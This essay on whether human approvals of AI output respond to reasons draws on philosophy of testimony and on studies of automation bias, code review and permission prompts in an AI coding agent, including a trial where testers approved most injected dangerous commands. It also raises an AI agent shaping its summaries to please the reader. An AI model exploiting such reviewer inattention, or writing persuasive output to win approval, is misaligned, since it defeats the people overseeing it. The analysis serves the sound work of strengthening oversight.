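Suppose an AI system that is right about 90% of proofs judges valid the algebraic geometry proof that the journal editor can't follow. Any verdict of her own would be a guess, which is right half the time whether or not the system is right. Weighing her guess with the system's verdict therefore leaves the probability that the proof is valid at 90%, the same as if she pre-empted her own judgement by relying on the system's verdict alone.

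The two accounts therefore recommend the same act. Dormandy says that pre-emption applies trivially to someone with no reasons of her own, because she has none to replace. Jäger counts himself and Dormandy among those who hold a moderate position, accepting pre-emption when a person is clueless and the authority is known to be reliable. Whichever account the editor prefers, whether she accepts the proof or sends it to a geometer will depend on how reliable the system is and how bad it would be to publish a false theorem.

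She can still use reasons that concern the source, such as evidence that the system often misses errors in long proofs or that a second system rejected this proof. But if the journal requires editors to weigh the system's verdict together with their own assessment of the mathematics, she can't comply, because she has no assessment of her own.

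## How to tell whether approvals respond to reasons

Whether the engineer was responding to the code, the agent's record or her queue depends on what she would have done if one of them had been different. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza built a theory of moral responsibility on such questions, and their theory suggests experiments a company could run.

### Recognising a reason and reacting to it

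In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, Fischer and Ravizza (2012, first published 1998) hold that a person guides her action when the mechanism that produces it is her own and responds to reasons. By a mechanism they mean the process that actually leads to the action, such as careful deliberation or habit. If the engineer approves by habit at the end of a long queue, the fact that she would have found the fault in a free week is irrelevant, because she would then have used a different process. A fair test of her approvals therefore has to give her the same twenty minutes and the same queue.

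Responding to reasons requires receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the capacity to act on the reasons one recognises. An engineer who notices a rounding error but merges the change because the release ships today has recognised a reason without acting on it. Her colleague would hold back any change in which he saw an error, but he approves the same change because he misses the error. More time or training might help him notice such errors, but it wouldn't help the engineer, who had already noticed this one.

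Fischer and Ravizza then ask how responsive a mechanism must be. A strong standard requires that the person would recognise and act on any sufficient reason to do otherwise. This is too demanding, because anyone who knows that he shouldn't steal and steals anyway would not be responsible. A weak standard requires only one possible situation in which he would refrain for a good reason. But people can meet that standard while responding to reasons in what Fischer and Ravizza call strange patterns. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* discusses a shoplifter who meets the weak standard although, intuitively, he isn't responsible. An engineer would show a strange pattern if she held back changes that would cost the company $1,000 but approved changes that would cost it $2,000.

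Fischer and Ravizza's solution is to set a stricter requirement for receptivity (recognising reasons) than for reactivity (reacting to them). The reasons a person would recognise have to form a pattern that other people can understand, but she needs to react to only some of them. Fischer and Ravizza defend the weaker requirement by claiming that reactivity is "all of a piece", so a mechanism that can react to one good reason can react to any. *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) disputes this, arguing from the case of psychopaths that receptivity and reactivity each divide into at least two systems, so a person could react to one kind of reason and not to another.

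The objection is plausible for people who review code. An engineer might stop every change that exposes card numbers and let most rounding errors through. Holding back one change because of a fault would be enough to show weak reactivity, but the company needs to measure how often she does so for each kind of fault.

### Two tests

A quality test varies the output and keeps the source the same. The company gives its engineers a set of code changes from one agent, all with the same record and the same style of summary. Some changes are sound, and others contain a fault that an expert has confirmed. If the engineers approve the sound ones more often, their decisions depend at least partly on the code.

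The AI reviewer's recommendation also has to stay the same. Otherwise an engineer who always followed a reliable reviewer without opening a file would seem very good at telling sound code from faulty code.

A source test varies the known reliability of the source and keeps the output the same. Two groups of engineers review identical code. One group learns that the agent has been right in 95% of similar cases, and the other that it has been right in 60%. The test uses two groups because an engineer who saw the same change twice would probably remember it. The two figures should lie on either side of the reliability below which merging isn't worthwhile. If a fault would do five times as much harm as a sound change does good, that threshold is 5/6, or about 83%. An engineer with no other evidence should then merge at 95% but not at 60%. If a fault would do only half as much harm as a sound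 change does good, engineers should merge at either figure, so merging in both groups wouldn't show that they had ignored the agent's record.

There are four possible results:

| Do approvals change with quality? | Do approvals change with the source's reliability? | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The approver responds to first-order and source-based reasons |
| Yes | No | She responds only to what she finds in the output |
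| No | Yes | She defers, and her deference depends on the record |
| No | No | She responds to something else, such as the queue |

An approver who responds to the quality of the output but not to the agent's record may be behaving sensibly if she has had time to check everything, since a week spent reading the code would make the record almost irrelevant. If she has had only twenty minutes, she is ignoring useful evidence. The journal editor with a proof she can't follow can at best do the opposite, responding to the record but not to quality. She is then responding to reasons, but they are all source-based, so the journal learns nothing about this proof from her approval that it couldn't have learned from the record.

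If approvals change with neither the faults nor the records, the obvious explanation is that the approver approves whatever arrives. But the faults may have been too subtle for anyone to find in twenty minutes, and she may have had good reason to doubt the records. A company could check whether the faults were too subtle by asking whether any reviewer found them under the same conditions.

Approvals can pass the quality test even when people can't verify the outputs. The engineer can't establish in twenty minutes that the code is correct, but she can see some faults on a quick reading. She could also pass the test for a bad reason. If the faulty changes happen to be longer or untidier than the sound ones, she may be responding to length or untidiness instead of the faults.

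### Measuring sensitivity to quality

The quality test produces two numbers, the share of sound outputs that someone approves and the share of faulty ones. Psychologists combine such numbers into a measure called d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = z(share of sound outputs approved) − z(share of faulty outputs approved)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. d′ is based on a model in which each output gives the approver an impression of its quality, and she approves it if the impression is good enough. Sound outputs make a better impression on average than faulty ones, but the impressions overlap. If both sets of impressions follow normal curves with the same spread, d′ is the distance between their averages. It is 0 for someone who can't tell sound outputs from faulty ones, however many she approves.

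Suppose two approvers each review 900 sound outputs and 100 faulty ones.

| | Approver A | Approver B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound outputs approved | 882 (98%) | 855 (95%) |
| Faulty outputs approved | 97 (97%) | 40 (40%) |
| Right decisions | 885 (88.5%) | 915 (91.5%) |
| d′ | 2.054 − 1.881 ≈ 0.17 | 1.645 − (−0.253) ≈ 1.90 |

These approvers differ by only three percentage points in their share of right decisions, yet B stops 60 of the 100 faults and A stops 3. Overall accuracy hides this difference because it mostly measures how people treat sound outputs, which make up nine in ten of the total. Someone who approved all 1,000 outputs without reading any would be right 90% of the time, which is better than A and nearly as good as B.

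The difference matters more when faults do a lot of harm. If each sound output approved scores 1 and each faulty one scores −5, A's approvals total 882 − 485 = 397 and B's total 855 − 200 = 655. Approving everything would total 400, so the company would do slightly better without A.

d′ doesn't measure how strict an approver is. A more lenient approver with the same d′ as B might approve 99% of sound outputs and about 67% of faulty ones. She would be right 92.4% of the time, more often than B, although she would let through 27 more faults. A company that rewarded its reviewers for overall accuracy would therefore encourage them to approve more. A stricter approver with the same d′ might approve 74% of sound outputs and 10% of faulty ones, and would be right only 76% of the time. Which approver the company should prefer depends on how much harm a fault does.

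The measure also requires many faulty outputs. Even with 100, the 95% confidence interval for A's d′ runs from about −0.4 to 0.7, so she may not be responding to quality at all. B's runs from about 1.6 to 2.2. Few companies will find 100 confirmed faults in ordinary work, which is one reason researchers create them for experiments.

### Experiments with wrong recommendations

Automation bias is the tendency to favour suggestions from automated systems. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested it by having 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each mammogram. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

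| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to readers' accuracy when the suggestion was right, but a large difference when it was wrong. A hospital that looked only at cases with correct suggestions would therefore think all three groups equally good. The very experienced readers were evidently responding more to the images, but even they were wrong in most of the cases where the suggestion was wrong.

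These figures don't give d′, because a radiologist can rate a mammogram wrongly without following the suggestion. The readers were also not obviously unreasonable to give the system weight. It had just been right on 10 out of 10 cases, so anyone who agreed with those suggestions had some reason to trust the next one. But a perfect record on ten cases is compatible with a success rate as low as 69%, and the system was then right on 28 of the remaining 40, or 70%. The readers may have been responding to a source-based reason but overestimating its strength. A source test, with different groups seeing different records, would have helped to settle this.

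A later experiment suggests one way a recommendation can make an approver less sensitive to the output. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on a radiology news site, reports that the median share of cancers readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested there was none. The readers also looked at those cancers less often and for less time. The wrong suggestion may therefore have led them to see less, not just outweighed what they saw. If so, telling them to weigh the suggestion against their own evidence would come too late.

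These results may be specific to mammograms. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than whichever was better alone. MIT Sloan reports that combining them was most promising where people already outperformed the AI, and in tasks that involve creating content.

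This is a demanding comparison, since a team can beat the average of its members and still do worse than the better one. But someone who could tell when the AI was wrong would overrule it in those cases and outperform the AI alone. The average result suggests that people usually couldn't do this well enough. It doesn't show whether they followed too many bad recommendations or rejected too many good ones, because the comparison measures only overall performance. The experiments also predate today's AI systems, which are much more accurate, so people now have fewer mistakes to catch and would do more damage by overruling the system at random.

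### Cognitive surrender

More recent experiments come closer to a pure quality test. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way.

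In the first experiment, participants without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones, even though they consulted it only about half the time. Having the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, and people who received more wrong answers weren't significantly less confident.

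A second experiment gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle. In a third, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after every puzzle whether they were right. The table gives the share of the chatbot's answers that people followed when they consulted it, and the d′ values calculated from those shares.

| Experiment and condition | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | d′ |
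|---|---|---|---|
| First | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.62 |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.19 |
| Second, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.14 |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.31 |
| Third, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.22 |

The values are rough because they pool different people and different puzzles. The apparent effect of the time limit could be due to chance, since Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that it changed how well people discriminated. The effect of payment and feedback was much clearer.

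Participants who received money and feedback must have become better at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones, probably by working through the puzzles themselves. If its record had only made them more suspicious, they would have followed fewer of its right answers too, but they followed slightly more. The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback was responsible, because participants received either both or neither.

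Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny. They count every case in which someone consulted the chatbot and followed a wrong answer, which was 73.2% of the cases where it was wrong. This probably includes some people who did think about the puzzle. The wrong answer was the one people tend to reach unaided, so a participant could have tried the puzzle, arrived at 10 cents and then seen that the chatbot gave the same answer. The fall in accuracy, from 45.8% among people working alone to 31.5% among those given a wrong chatbot answer, is better evidence that the chatbot did harm, because the people working alone were also prone to that mistake.

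These puzzles are also easy to check. Anyone who adds 10 cents to $1.10 can see the total is wrong. People who don't check an answer they could verify in seconds seem unlikely to do better with 4,000 lines of code, although a professional has more to lose from a mistake.

### A trial with professional testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test with people closer to the engineer's position. In manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user for permission before it runs a command. A research company had 1,053 paid professional testers work with it, and once in each session the company replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic classifier, which reviews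 commands in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

The commands were clearly dangerous, so lack of skill is unlikely to explain the low refusal rate. But the testers weren't working on their own code and knew they were being evaluated, so they may have assumed nothing could go wrong. Anthropic also published the figures to support its decision to make the classifier the default.

The test supplies only half of what d′ requires, because Anthropic's article doesn't say how many harmless requests the testers approved. If they approved 97% of them, then

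d′ = z(0.97) − z(0.864) ≈ 0.78,

but if they approved 90%, it would be about 0.18. The classifier's 89% has the same gap, since a classifier that blocked nearly everything would also block most dangerous commands. The decline over a session is ambiguous too. Testers may have stopped reading the requests, which would lower d′, or they may have gone on reading and become more lenient. Shorter sessions might help with both, but clearer requests would help only with the first.

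### What approval rates show

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. *The human in the loop illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, quotes an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that frequent requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. The approval rate alone doesn't show that this happens, though it may well.

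Let s be the share of requests that are harmless, H the share of harmless requests that users approve and F the share of dangerous ones that they approve. Then

approval rate = s × H + (1 − s) × F.

Suppose 970 of 1,000 requests are harmless. A perfect reviewer approves exactly those 970, or 97%. A reviewer who refuses 30 requests at random also approves 97%, including about 29 of the 30 dangerous ones. Different combinations of H and F can produce the same approval rate, and d′ depends on both, so the rate alone does not determine d′. A rate of 100% would be right if every request were harmless.

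The rate also leaves out many decisions. About half of Claude Code's active command-line users have written a rule that approves some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off. People who have stopped reading requests may well have switched them off, in which case their decisions no longer count toward the 97%. The rise from 93% could reflect safer commands, different users or less attention.

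A comparison within the same product is a little more informative. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, so they don't agree to everything the agent proposes. They can judge a plan more easily than a shell command, because a plan describes what the agent intends to do and they know what they asked for. But a user may reject a plan because she has changed her mind, and neither a high rejection rate nor a high approval rate proves whether she is telling good plans from bad ones.

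Outcomes don't settle whether approvals respond to reasons. In sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users chose their own mode, and some may keep manual approval for their riskiest work. The sessions were also not a random sample, and an AI model graded the harm. The figures show that people approved some harmful actions, but not how many they stopped.

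### Code review under rising output

He and colleagues studied a company where the number of changes rose quickly. As the load on each reviewer doubled, the share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about 50%. The median reviewer kept commenting in about three reviews a month while the number of silent approvals roughly doubled.

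If reviewers commented whenever they found a problem, twice as many changes should have produced more reviews with comments, unless the changes had improved. The steady three a month looks more like reviewers spreading a fixed amount of attention over more code. This isn't conclusive, because the share of pull requests that an AI reviewer examined rose from about 19% to 84%, and AI reviewers may have dealt with problems that people would otherwise have mentioned.

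However, people were evidently still engaging with some of the code that the company labelled as written by AI. Among changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those with the label received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. The extra time could also have been spent waiting for a busy reviewer, and He and colleagues warn that the label may reflect complexity that they couldn't measure.

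None of this amounts to a quality test, because nobody knows which changes were faulty when reviewers approved them. The company could run a rough one by having experts examine a random sample of approved and rejected changes, then comparing the approval rates for sound and faulty changes. The sample would have to include rejected changes, because approved changes alone would show how many faults reviewers missed but not how many they caught.

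### Why it is not enough to ask

People can sincerely give reasons that played no part in their decisions, as the choice-blindness experiments with swapped photographs suggest. It would be much easier to ask the engineer why she approved the change, but even if she sincerely said that the refund code looked right, that might not be why she approved it.

In the original experiment, reported in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of faces each and used a hidden second card to make the swap for three of the pairs. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at once. Counting the swaps they said afterwards that they had noticed, they detected no more than 26%. They were no better at noticing swaps between faces that looked very different, but they did somewhat better with unlimited time to choose.

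The researchers then compared the reasons people gave for real choices with those they gave after a swap. Three raters, who didn't know which were which, scored each explanation for confidence, detail and emotion, and the scores showed no difference between the two groups. Some explanations couldn't have been true, as when a participant who had picked a blonde woman said he chose her for her dark hair. Others were left over from the real choice, as when a participant praised the smile of a woman who wasn't smiling. In most cases, nobody could tell whether the reason came from the real choice or was made up after the swap.

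Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swap but were too polite to mention it. It is also harder to see why politeness would lead people to invent such detailed reasons. The effect also appears with other choices. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, secretly swapped jams and teas that people had just chosen, and participants detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even with tastes as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they missed at least half. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* (2013) reports that earlier studies had consistently found that only 20–35% of participants detected the manipulation.

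These experiments suggest that a person can give a confident, detailed explanation just as easily when her actual reasons had nothing to do with it. If so, confidence and detail are poor evidence of her actual reasons. The experiments don't show that people usually misreport their reasons, because participants had to explain choices they hadn't made, which hardly ever happens in ordinary life. Choosing a face or a jam is also a matter of taste, with little at stake and often no clear reason to remember, while an engineer who has found a specific error can point to the line.

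This is a particular problem for approvals of AI output, because the agent's summary supplies ready-made reasons. An engineer who approved the change just to clear her queue can reread the summary and report that the refund logic handles partial payments correctly. It would be better to ask her to locate the code that does this, since somebody can check her answer. But a correct answer would show only that she knows the code now. Even if she already knew it when she approved the change, she might have approved it because of the queue.

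Her stated reason is more useful as a prediction, which the company can test. If she approved the change because the refund code looked right, she should approve fewer changes in which the refund code is visibly wrong. If she approves just as many, the look of the refund code probably wasn't why she approved the change, even if her explanation was convincing.

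## Who answers when the approval is challenged

Suppose a month after the engineer merges the 4,000 lines, a colleague in customer support asks her why she believed the refunds would work. She can tell him about the 150 lines she read, but for the rest she has to refer him to the agent's summary or its record. Passing on a question like this is called epistemic buck-passing. It normally works because the person who made the claim can answer for it, but it is less clear who can answer for what an AI system wrote.

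### Referring a challenge to the speaker

Boyd (2022), in *Testimonial Epistemic Rights in Online Spaces*, gives the example of a friend who tells you that the Blue Jays beat the Royals last night. If you repeat this and someone doubts it, you can tell them to ask your friend. If the Blue Jays in fact lost, you can complain to your friend. According to Boyd, these rights to refer challenges and to complain come with testimony, which means learning something from what somebody tells you. They don't come with perception, memory or inference, where you work the matter out for yourself. If an artist fills a park with realistic holograms of cherry blossom, you can blame him for causing your false belief, but not for doing bad research on your behalf.

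Sanford Goldberg argued in 2006 that the right to pass the buck comes from relying on a rational being. As Boyd explains his view, a hearer can expect a speaker to have met her epistemic responsibilities, such as checking before she spoke. Nobody can expect this of an instrument, because the demands of rationality don't apply to it. Goldberg leaves open whether the hearer needs her own reasons to believe the speaker. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists require the hearer to have positive reasons for thinking that the speaker is reliable. Anti-reductionists deny this.

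A barometer's reading is evidence of the air pressure, unless someone is entering the readings by hand to make people believe something. Maitra and Nolan's *Why Take Our Word For It?* (2008) uses this example to illustrate the puzzle that Richard Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) starts from. Speech is always deliberate in this way, so it is puzzling that it counts as more than doctored evidence. Moran argues that a speaker gives her assurance by presenting herself as accountable for the truth of what she says, and that a hearer who accepts it gains a reason for belief that isn't evidence. For example, Irene relies on her own eyes when Dean points to a cockatoo on his balcony, but if he tells her that one was there this morning, he shares responsibility for her belief. She then needs no evidence of her own about cockatoos, although both of them must assume that Dean is knowledgeable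 and trustworthy.

McMyler (2013), in *The epistemic significance of address*, argues that only people whom a speaker addresses have the right to refer challenges back to the speaker. Suppose Dean warns Irene about the spiders near his house while Aaron listens from behind a fence. Aaron has as much evidence as Irene, but on McMyler's view only she can refer a challenge back to Dean. Similarly, a team that finds the engineer's approval in an archive and reuses the code has the same evidence as the team she approved it for, but perhaps no right to demand that she defend her approval.

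McMyler also thinks that the relationship between speaker and hearer gives the hearer her reason to believe. The speaker accepts responsibility for meeting challenges, and the hearer acknowledges this. The hearer must also judge the speaker to be competent, and near the end of *Testimony, Trust, and Authority* (2011), McMyler adds that the speaker must in fact be competent and reliable. Edward Hinchman objects in a review of the book that this added condition then provides all the evidence. Accepting responsibility for a claim doesn't by itself make the claim more likely to be true.

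The objection is convincing. If the engineer wrote "I take full responsibility for this change", the refunds would be no more likely to work unless her willingness to write it showed that she had read the code carefully. Maitra and Nolan explain how it could show this. A speaker stakes her reputation on what she says. The more she would lose by being wrong, the more reason she has to check first, so her decision to speak is evidence that she has checked. An AI agent's developer also has a reputation, but one faulty change among millions will hardly affect it, so the developer has less to lose than a colleague who says that he has read the code.

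These views about who answers for a claim don't settle whether the claim replaces the hearer's own reasons. Hinchman's *Assertion and Testimony* compares two models of telling. In the first, telling resembles commanding and gives the hearer a pre-emptive reason, one that replaces her own. In the second, which Hinchman prefers, telling resembles advising and promising, and the reason it gives isn't pre-emptive. So a hearer could have a right to refer challenges to a speaker and still weigh what the speaker told her against her own doubts.

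### How much the hearer can pass on

In an example from Maitra and Nolan, Irene tells Dean that a certain road is a shortcut to Sydney, and they get hopelessly lost. When he complains, she could say "But Betsy told me", or she could add that Betsy has always given her good directions before. Maitra and Nolan think the shorter answer is no defence if Dean knows nothing about Betsy, while the longer one is much better. They conclude that Irene alone is responsible for her belief. This may go too far, since Irene can be at fault for trusting Betsy and Betsy for giving careless directions. But the example does suggest that a hearer who refers questions about a claim to her source still has to explain why she trusted that source.

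Baker and Clark (2017), in *Epistemic buck-passing and the interpersonal view of testimony*, distinguish a weaker notion of buck-passing from a stronger one. Goldberg had used buck-passing to argue that reductionists too can treat knowledge from testimony as unique. Baker and Clark argue that anti-reductionists can use the stronger notion to answer Goldberg and support their own position. One way to draw such a distinction is by what the hearer still owes a challenger. In a weak form, she can refer questions about the claim to the speaker but must defend her choice of source. In a strong form, the speaker's word is enough, and she needs no independent case for the speaker's reliability. Reductionists can easily accept the weak form because the hearer still needs reasons of her own, but the strong form conflicts with their view.

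In the weak form, the engineer can't defend her approval just by saying that the agent recommended the change. She also has to show that the agent's record supports trusting it with a change like this one. In the strong form, the recommendation would be enough, but only if the agent is the kind of thing that can take over the burden of defending it.

### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that no machine can take over this burden. Their argument runs as follows:

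1. To assert something is to perform an act for which one is answerable.
2. Machines cannot be answerable for their acts.
3. So machines cannot assert anything, and their outputs are not testimony.
4. So the outputs give no reason for belief or action until a person vouches for them.

The first premise comes from the American philosopher Robert Brandom. On his account, a person who asserts something commits herself to defending it and to accepting what follows from it. If she says that an object is made wholly of copper, she ought to agree that it conducts electricity, deny that it is made wholly of aluminium, and act accordingly. Brandom imagines a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but has no idea that he should grab his favourite toy and run. The child does not grasp what his words mean.

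Most writers on the ethics of AI accept the second premise, that machines can't be responsible. Sparrow and Flenady argue that we can hold someone responsible only if it makes sense to think of them feeling remorse or suffering punishment. They say we tell remorse from irritation by people's faces and voices, and a machine has no body that could show the difference. They admit that this argument is controversial, but their larger argument needs only its conclusion. They call the result a "testimony gap", by analogy with the "responsibility gap" that some philosophers find when a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be blamed.

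Brandom's parrot illustrates the third step. It is trained to squawk "That is red" whenever it sees something red, and it does so reliably. Brandom allows that a listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, as she could from a photocell's response. But the parrot hasn't claimed anything. When a person says that an object is red, others can use what he says as a premise and hold him to its consequences, such as that the object is coloured and isn't green. With the parrot, they can use only the correlation between its squawks and red things.

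To vouch for an output is to accept responsibility for its reliability. Sparrow and Flenady think people overlook the testimony gap because someone, such as a designer, manufacturer or regulator, has nearly always vouched for the machines they use. The person who vouches must be able to defend doing so. If she answers a challenge with "the machine said so", she has offered an excuse, not a justification, a distinction Sparrow and Flenady take from the philosopher John McDowell. The engineer's report that the agent called the refunds reliable might persuade her manager not to blame her, but it doesn't show that anyone should have believed the agent. The agent was right about 68 of its 100 long changes, which gives modest support for believing it.

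### No reason, or no testimonial reason

The last step of the argument seems to go too far. Sparrow and Flenady repeat Brandom's point that a listener can infer something from the parrot's squawk. If the parrot squawks much more often when something red is present than when nothing red is, its squawk is a reason to believe that something red is there, whether or not anybody answers for the parrot. Sparrow and Flenady also allow a person to observe that a machine's outputs track something and to form beliefs on that basis, provided she takes responsibility for doing so. But she could not sensibly form those beliefs if the outputs gave her no reason to believe anything until she had vouched for them.

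They qualify the claim by writing that a machine's assertions give no reason "in-and-of-themselves", which suggests a more defensible version. Maitra and Nolan point out that it would be foolish to trust a barometer from a garage sale without checking it, even if it happens to work. Yet people trust a radio announcer's report of the air pressure without checking the announcer. According to the encyclopedia's earlier entry on testimony (2006), one proposed rule is that it is correct to accept what a speaker asserts under normal conditions unless one has a special reason to object. The argument may show that AI outputs don't qualify for this default trust, but someone with good evidence that a system is reliable doesn't need it.

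Vouching also can't create the reason by itself. If it could, a manager who vouched for a useless agent without looking at its work would turn its output into a reason to merge. Sparrow and Flenady avoid this result by requiring the person who vouches to be suitably qualified and, in most cases, to have some way of telling whether the machine works properly. But if she can tell that it works, she has a reason to rely on it before she vouches. Their account is therefore open to Hinchman's objection to McMyler, that reliability supplies the evidence.

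Some outputs need neither a good record nor someone to vouch for them, because the user can rely on her own check. Given the factors of 8,633, she can multiply them herself, just as someone can look where Dean points and see the cockatoo. The same is true of any line of the summary that the engineer can check in the code.

Vouching still matters when a reason has to pass from one person to another. The colleague in customer support knows nothing about the agent, so he has no good reason to trust its summary until somebody he trusts tells him how reliable it is. If that person turns out to be wrong, he also has someone to complain to. So Sparrow and Flenady's argument establishes less than they claim. It shows that an AI output can't give the engineer a testimonial reason, but the output can still give her a source-based one. Any conclusion she draws from it is her own, and she has to defend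 it herself rather than send people to the agent.

### Whether AI outputs are like instrument readings

This suggests treating AI outputs as instrument readings. A nurse relies on a thermometer without holding it responsible for anything. If a doctor questions a reading, the nurse answers for it by saying when the thermometer was last calibrated or by taking the temperature again. Readings give reasons because they correlate with what they measure, and the person who relies on them has to know about the correlation or learn about it from someone who does.

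This is close to Goldberg's contrast between instruments and rational beings. On a rival view, the right to pass the buck comes from the norms of assertion, such as a norm that one should assert only what one knows. Boyd notes in passing that this view does not specify who performs the act, so in principle it allows an instrument to testify. But a hearer can rely on such a norm only if she can expect whoever makes the assertion to follow it. If a system produces sentences that look like assertions whether or not it could know what they state, the norm gives her little reassurance.

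The comparison with instruments is helpful but imperfect. A thermometer measures one quantity, so a few tests across its range are enough to calibrate it. The agent's summary may contain forty claims about different parts of the code, and a record of how many changes were sound doesn't show which of the forty to believe. The engineer can also use the content of a claim in a way that nobody can use a number on a dial. If the summary states that line 2,310 rejects any refund larger than the original payment, she can test whether a $60 refund on a $50 payment fails. Sparrow and Flenady hold that AI outputs have no conceptual content, and they acknowledge that a book by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defends the opposite view, but she can run the test whichever side is right.

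The other difference is less favourable to AI. Nobody enters the agent's sentences by hand, but if its developers trained it on people's approval, they may have shaped what it writes to suit the reader. It would then resemble the rigged barometer. Moran's solution for human speech was that the speaker answers for what she says, but the agent can't do this. In this respect its summary may be worse than an ordinary reading, because it shares the weakness of deliberate speech but lacks the speaker's assurance.

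### Whether a system can answer for itself

Unlike a parrot, the agent will give reasons if the engineer asks why it rounds refunds down, and it may correct the code if she objects. If asserting something means being ready to defend it, one could argue that a system that does this is making assertions.

Sparrow and Flenady anticipate part of this reply. They note that ChatGPT could already report that red things are coloured and that nothing is red and green all over. In their view this isn't enough, because the chatbot can't stop when a traffic light turns red and nobody can hold it responsible if it fails to. The point about stopping is weak because, as they mention, driverless cars are already on the roads, and those cars have to stop at red lights. A coding agent can act on what it writes too, for example by undoing a change after reporting that it contains a fault. So the reply to the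 objection has to rest on responsibility alone, and better answers from a system would not affect it unless they also gave people a reason to reject the second premise.

Answering a challenge is different from being responsible for a claim. Hinchman observes that a liar is still obliged to defend what she said, even though she can't or won't. The agent, by contrast, can respond to almost any question about the code, but it has no obligation to answer correctly and loses nothing if it is wrong. In Boyd's terms, the engineer can challenge the agent but has no one to complain to when its answers are false.

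The agent's answers can still be useful when she can check them. If it replies that it rounds down because the company's policy document requires it, she can open the document. But an answer she can't check is more output from the same source, so even a fluent defence of the rounding is weak evidence that the rounding is correct. If she referred a support colleague to the agent, the colleague would be no better able to judge the rounding than she was when she read the summary.

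### The chain of referral

If the agent can't answer for the change, the challenge has to go to people. Sparrow and Flenady note that someone who vouches for a machine usually relies on what other people say, for example about how its components perform or the conditions in which it works properly. For the engineer's change, those people include the developer that built the agent, an outside evaluator that tested it and the payments company that employs her, each of which can answer some challenges.

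| Who | Challenges they can answer | Challenges they can't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How did you train the agent, and what did you design it to do? | Is this change sound? |
| Evaluator | How well did the agent do in your tests, and who marked them? | Is the company's payments code like the test tasks? |
| Employer | Why do you use the agent for payments, and when does your log count a change as right? | What did the reviewer read? |
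| Engineer | Which lines did you read, and why did you merge the change? | Do the other 3,850 lines work? |

Suppose the support colleague follows up every referral. The engineer sends him to the log, which her employer keeps. Her employer says it chose the agent because the agent did well in an outside evaluation, and that an engineer approves every change before release. The evaluator says it used its own test tasks and has never seen the company's code. The agent's developer says it advises customers to have a person review whatever the agent writes, which brings him back to the engineer.

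Everyone may have told the truth, and each referral was reasonable for some question. The employer knows more about the log than the engineer does, and the evaluator knows more about the tests. But the colleague asked whether the refunds worked, and the answers were about the agent or the company's procedures. Nobody had examined most of the change, and he could not have learned that from any single answer.

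An ordinary chain of testimony doesn't have to be circular. If you heard the baseball score from a friend who heard it from her brother, the chain can end with the brother, who watched the game. Boyd observes that people who rely on testimony rely on work someone else has done. If a colleague with a free week had read all the code, the engineer could refer the question to him and he could answer it. In her case, the agent did the work, and it isn't answerable for the result.

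The people in the chain can also make one another's reasons for trusting the agent look stronger than they are. The engineer trusts the agent partly because her company adopted it, and the company may keep using it partly because engineers approve its changes. If the log counts approved changes as correct, her approval becomes part of the record the next reviewer relies on. That reviewer may then cite her decision as evidence for the agent, even though she based it on the agent's earlier record.

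Boyd argues that responsibility can be spread more widely where a community vets what its members share, as on social media. The original speaker still has the main responsibility for answering challenges, but those who vet the information share some of it because readers can reasonably expect the information to meet certain standards. A company that requires code review may create a similar expectation about merged code, but that expectation can be false. By the end of the period He and colleagues studied at one company, an employee who assumed that a person had looked at a given change would have been wrong about a third of the time.

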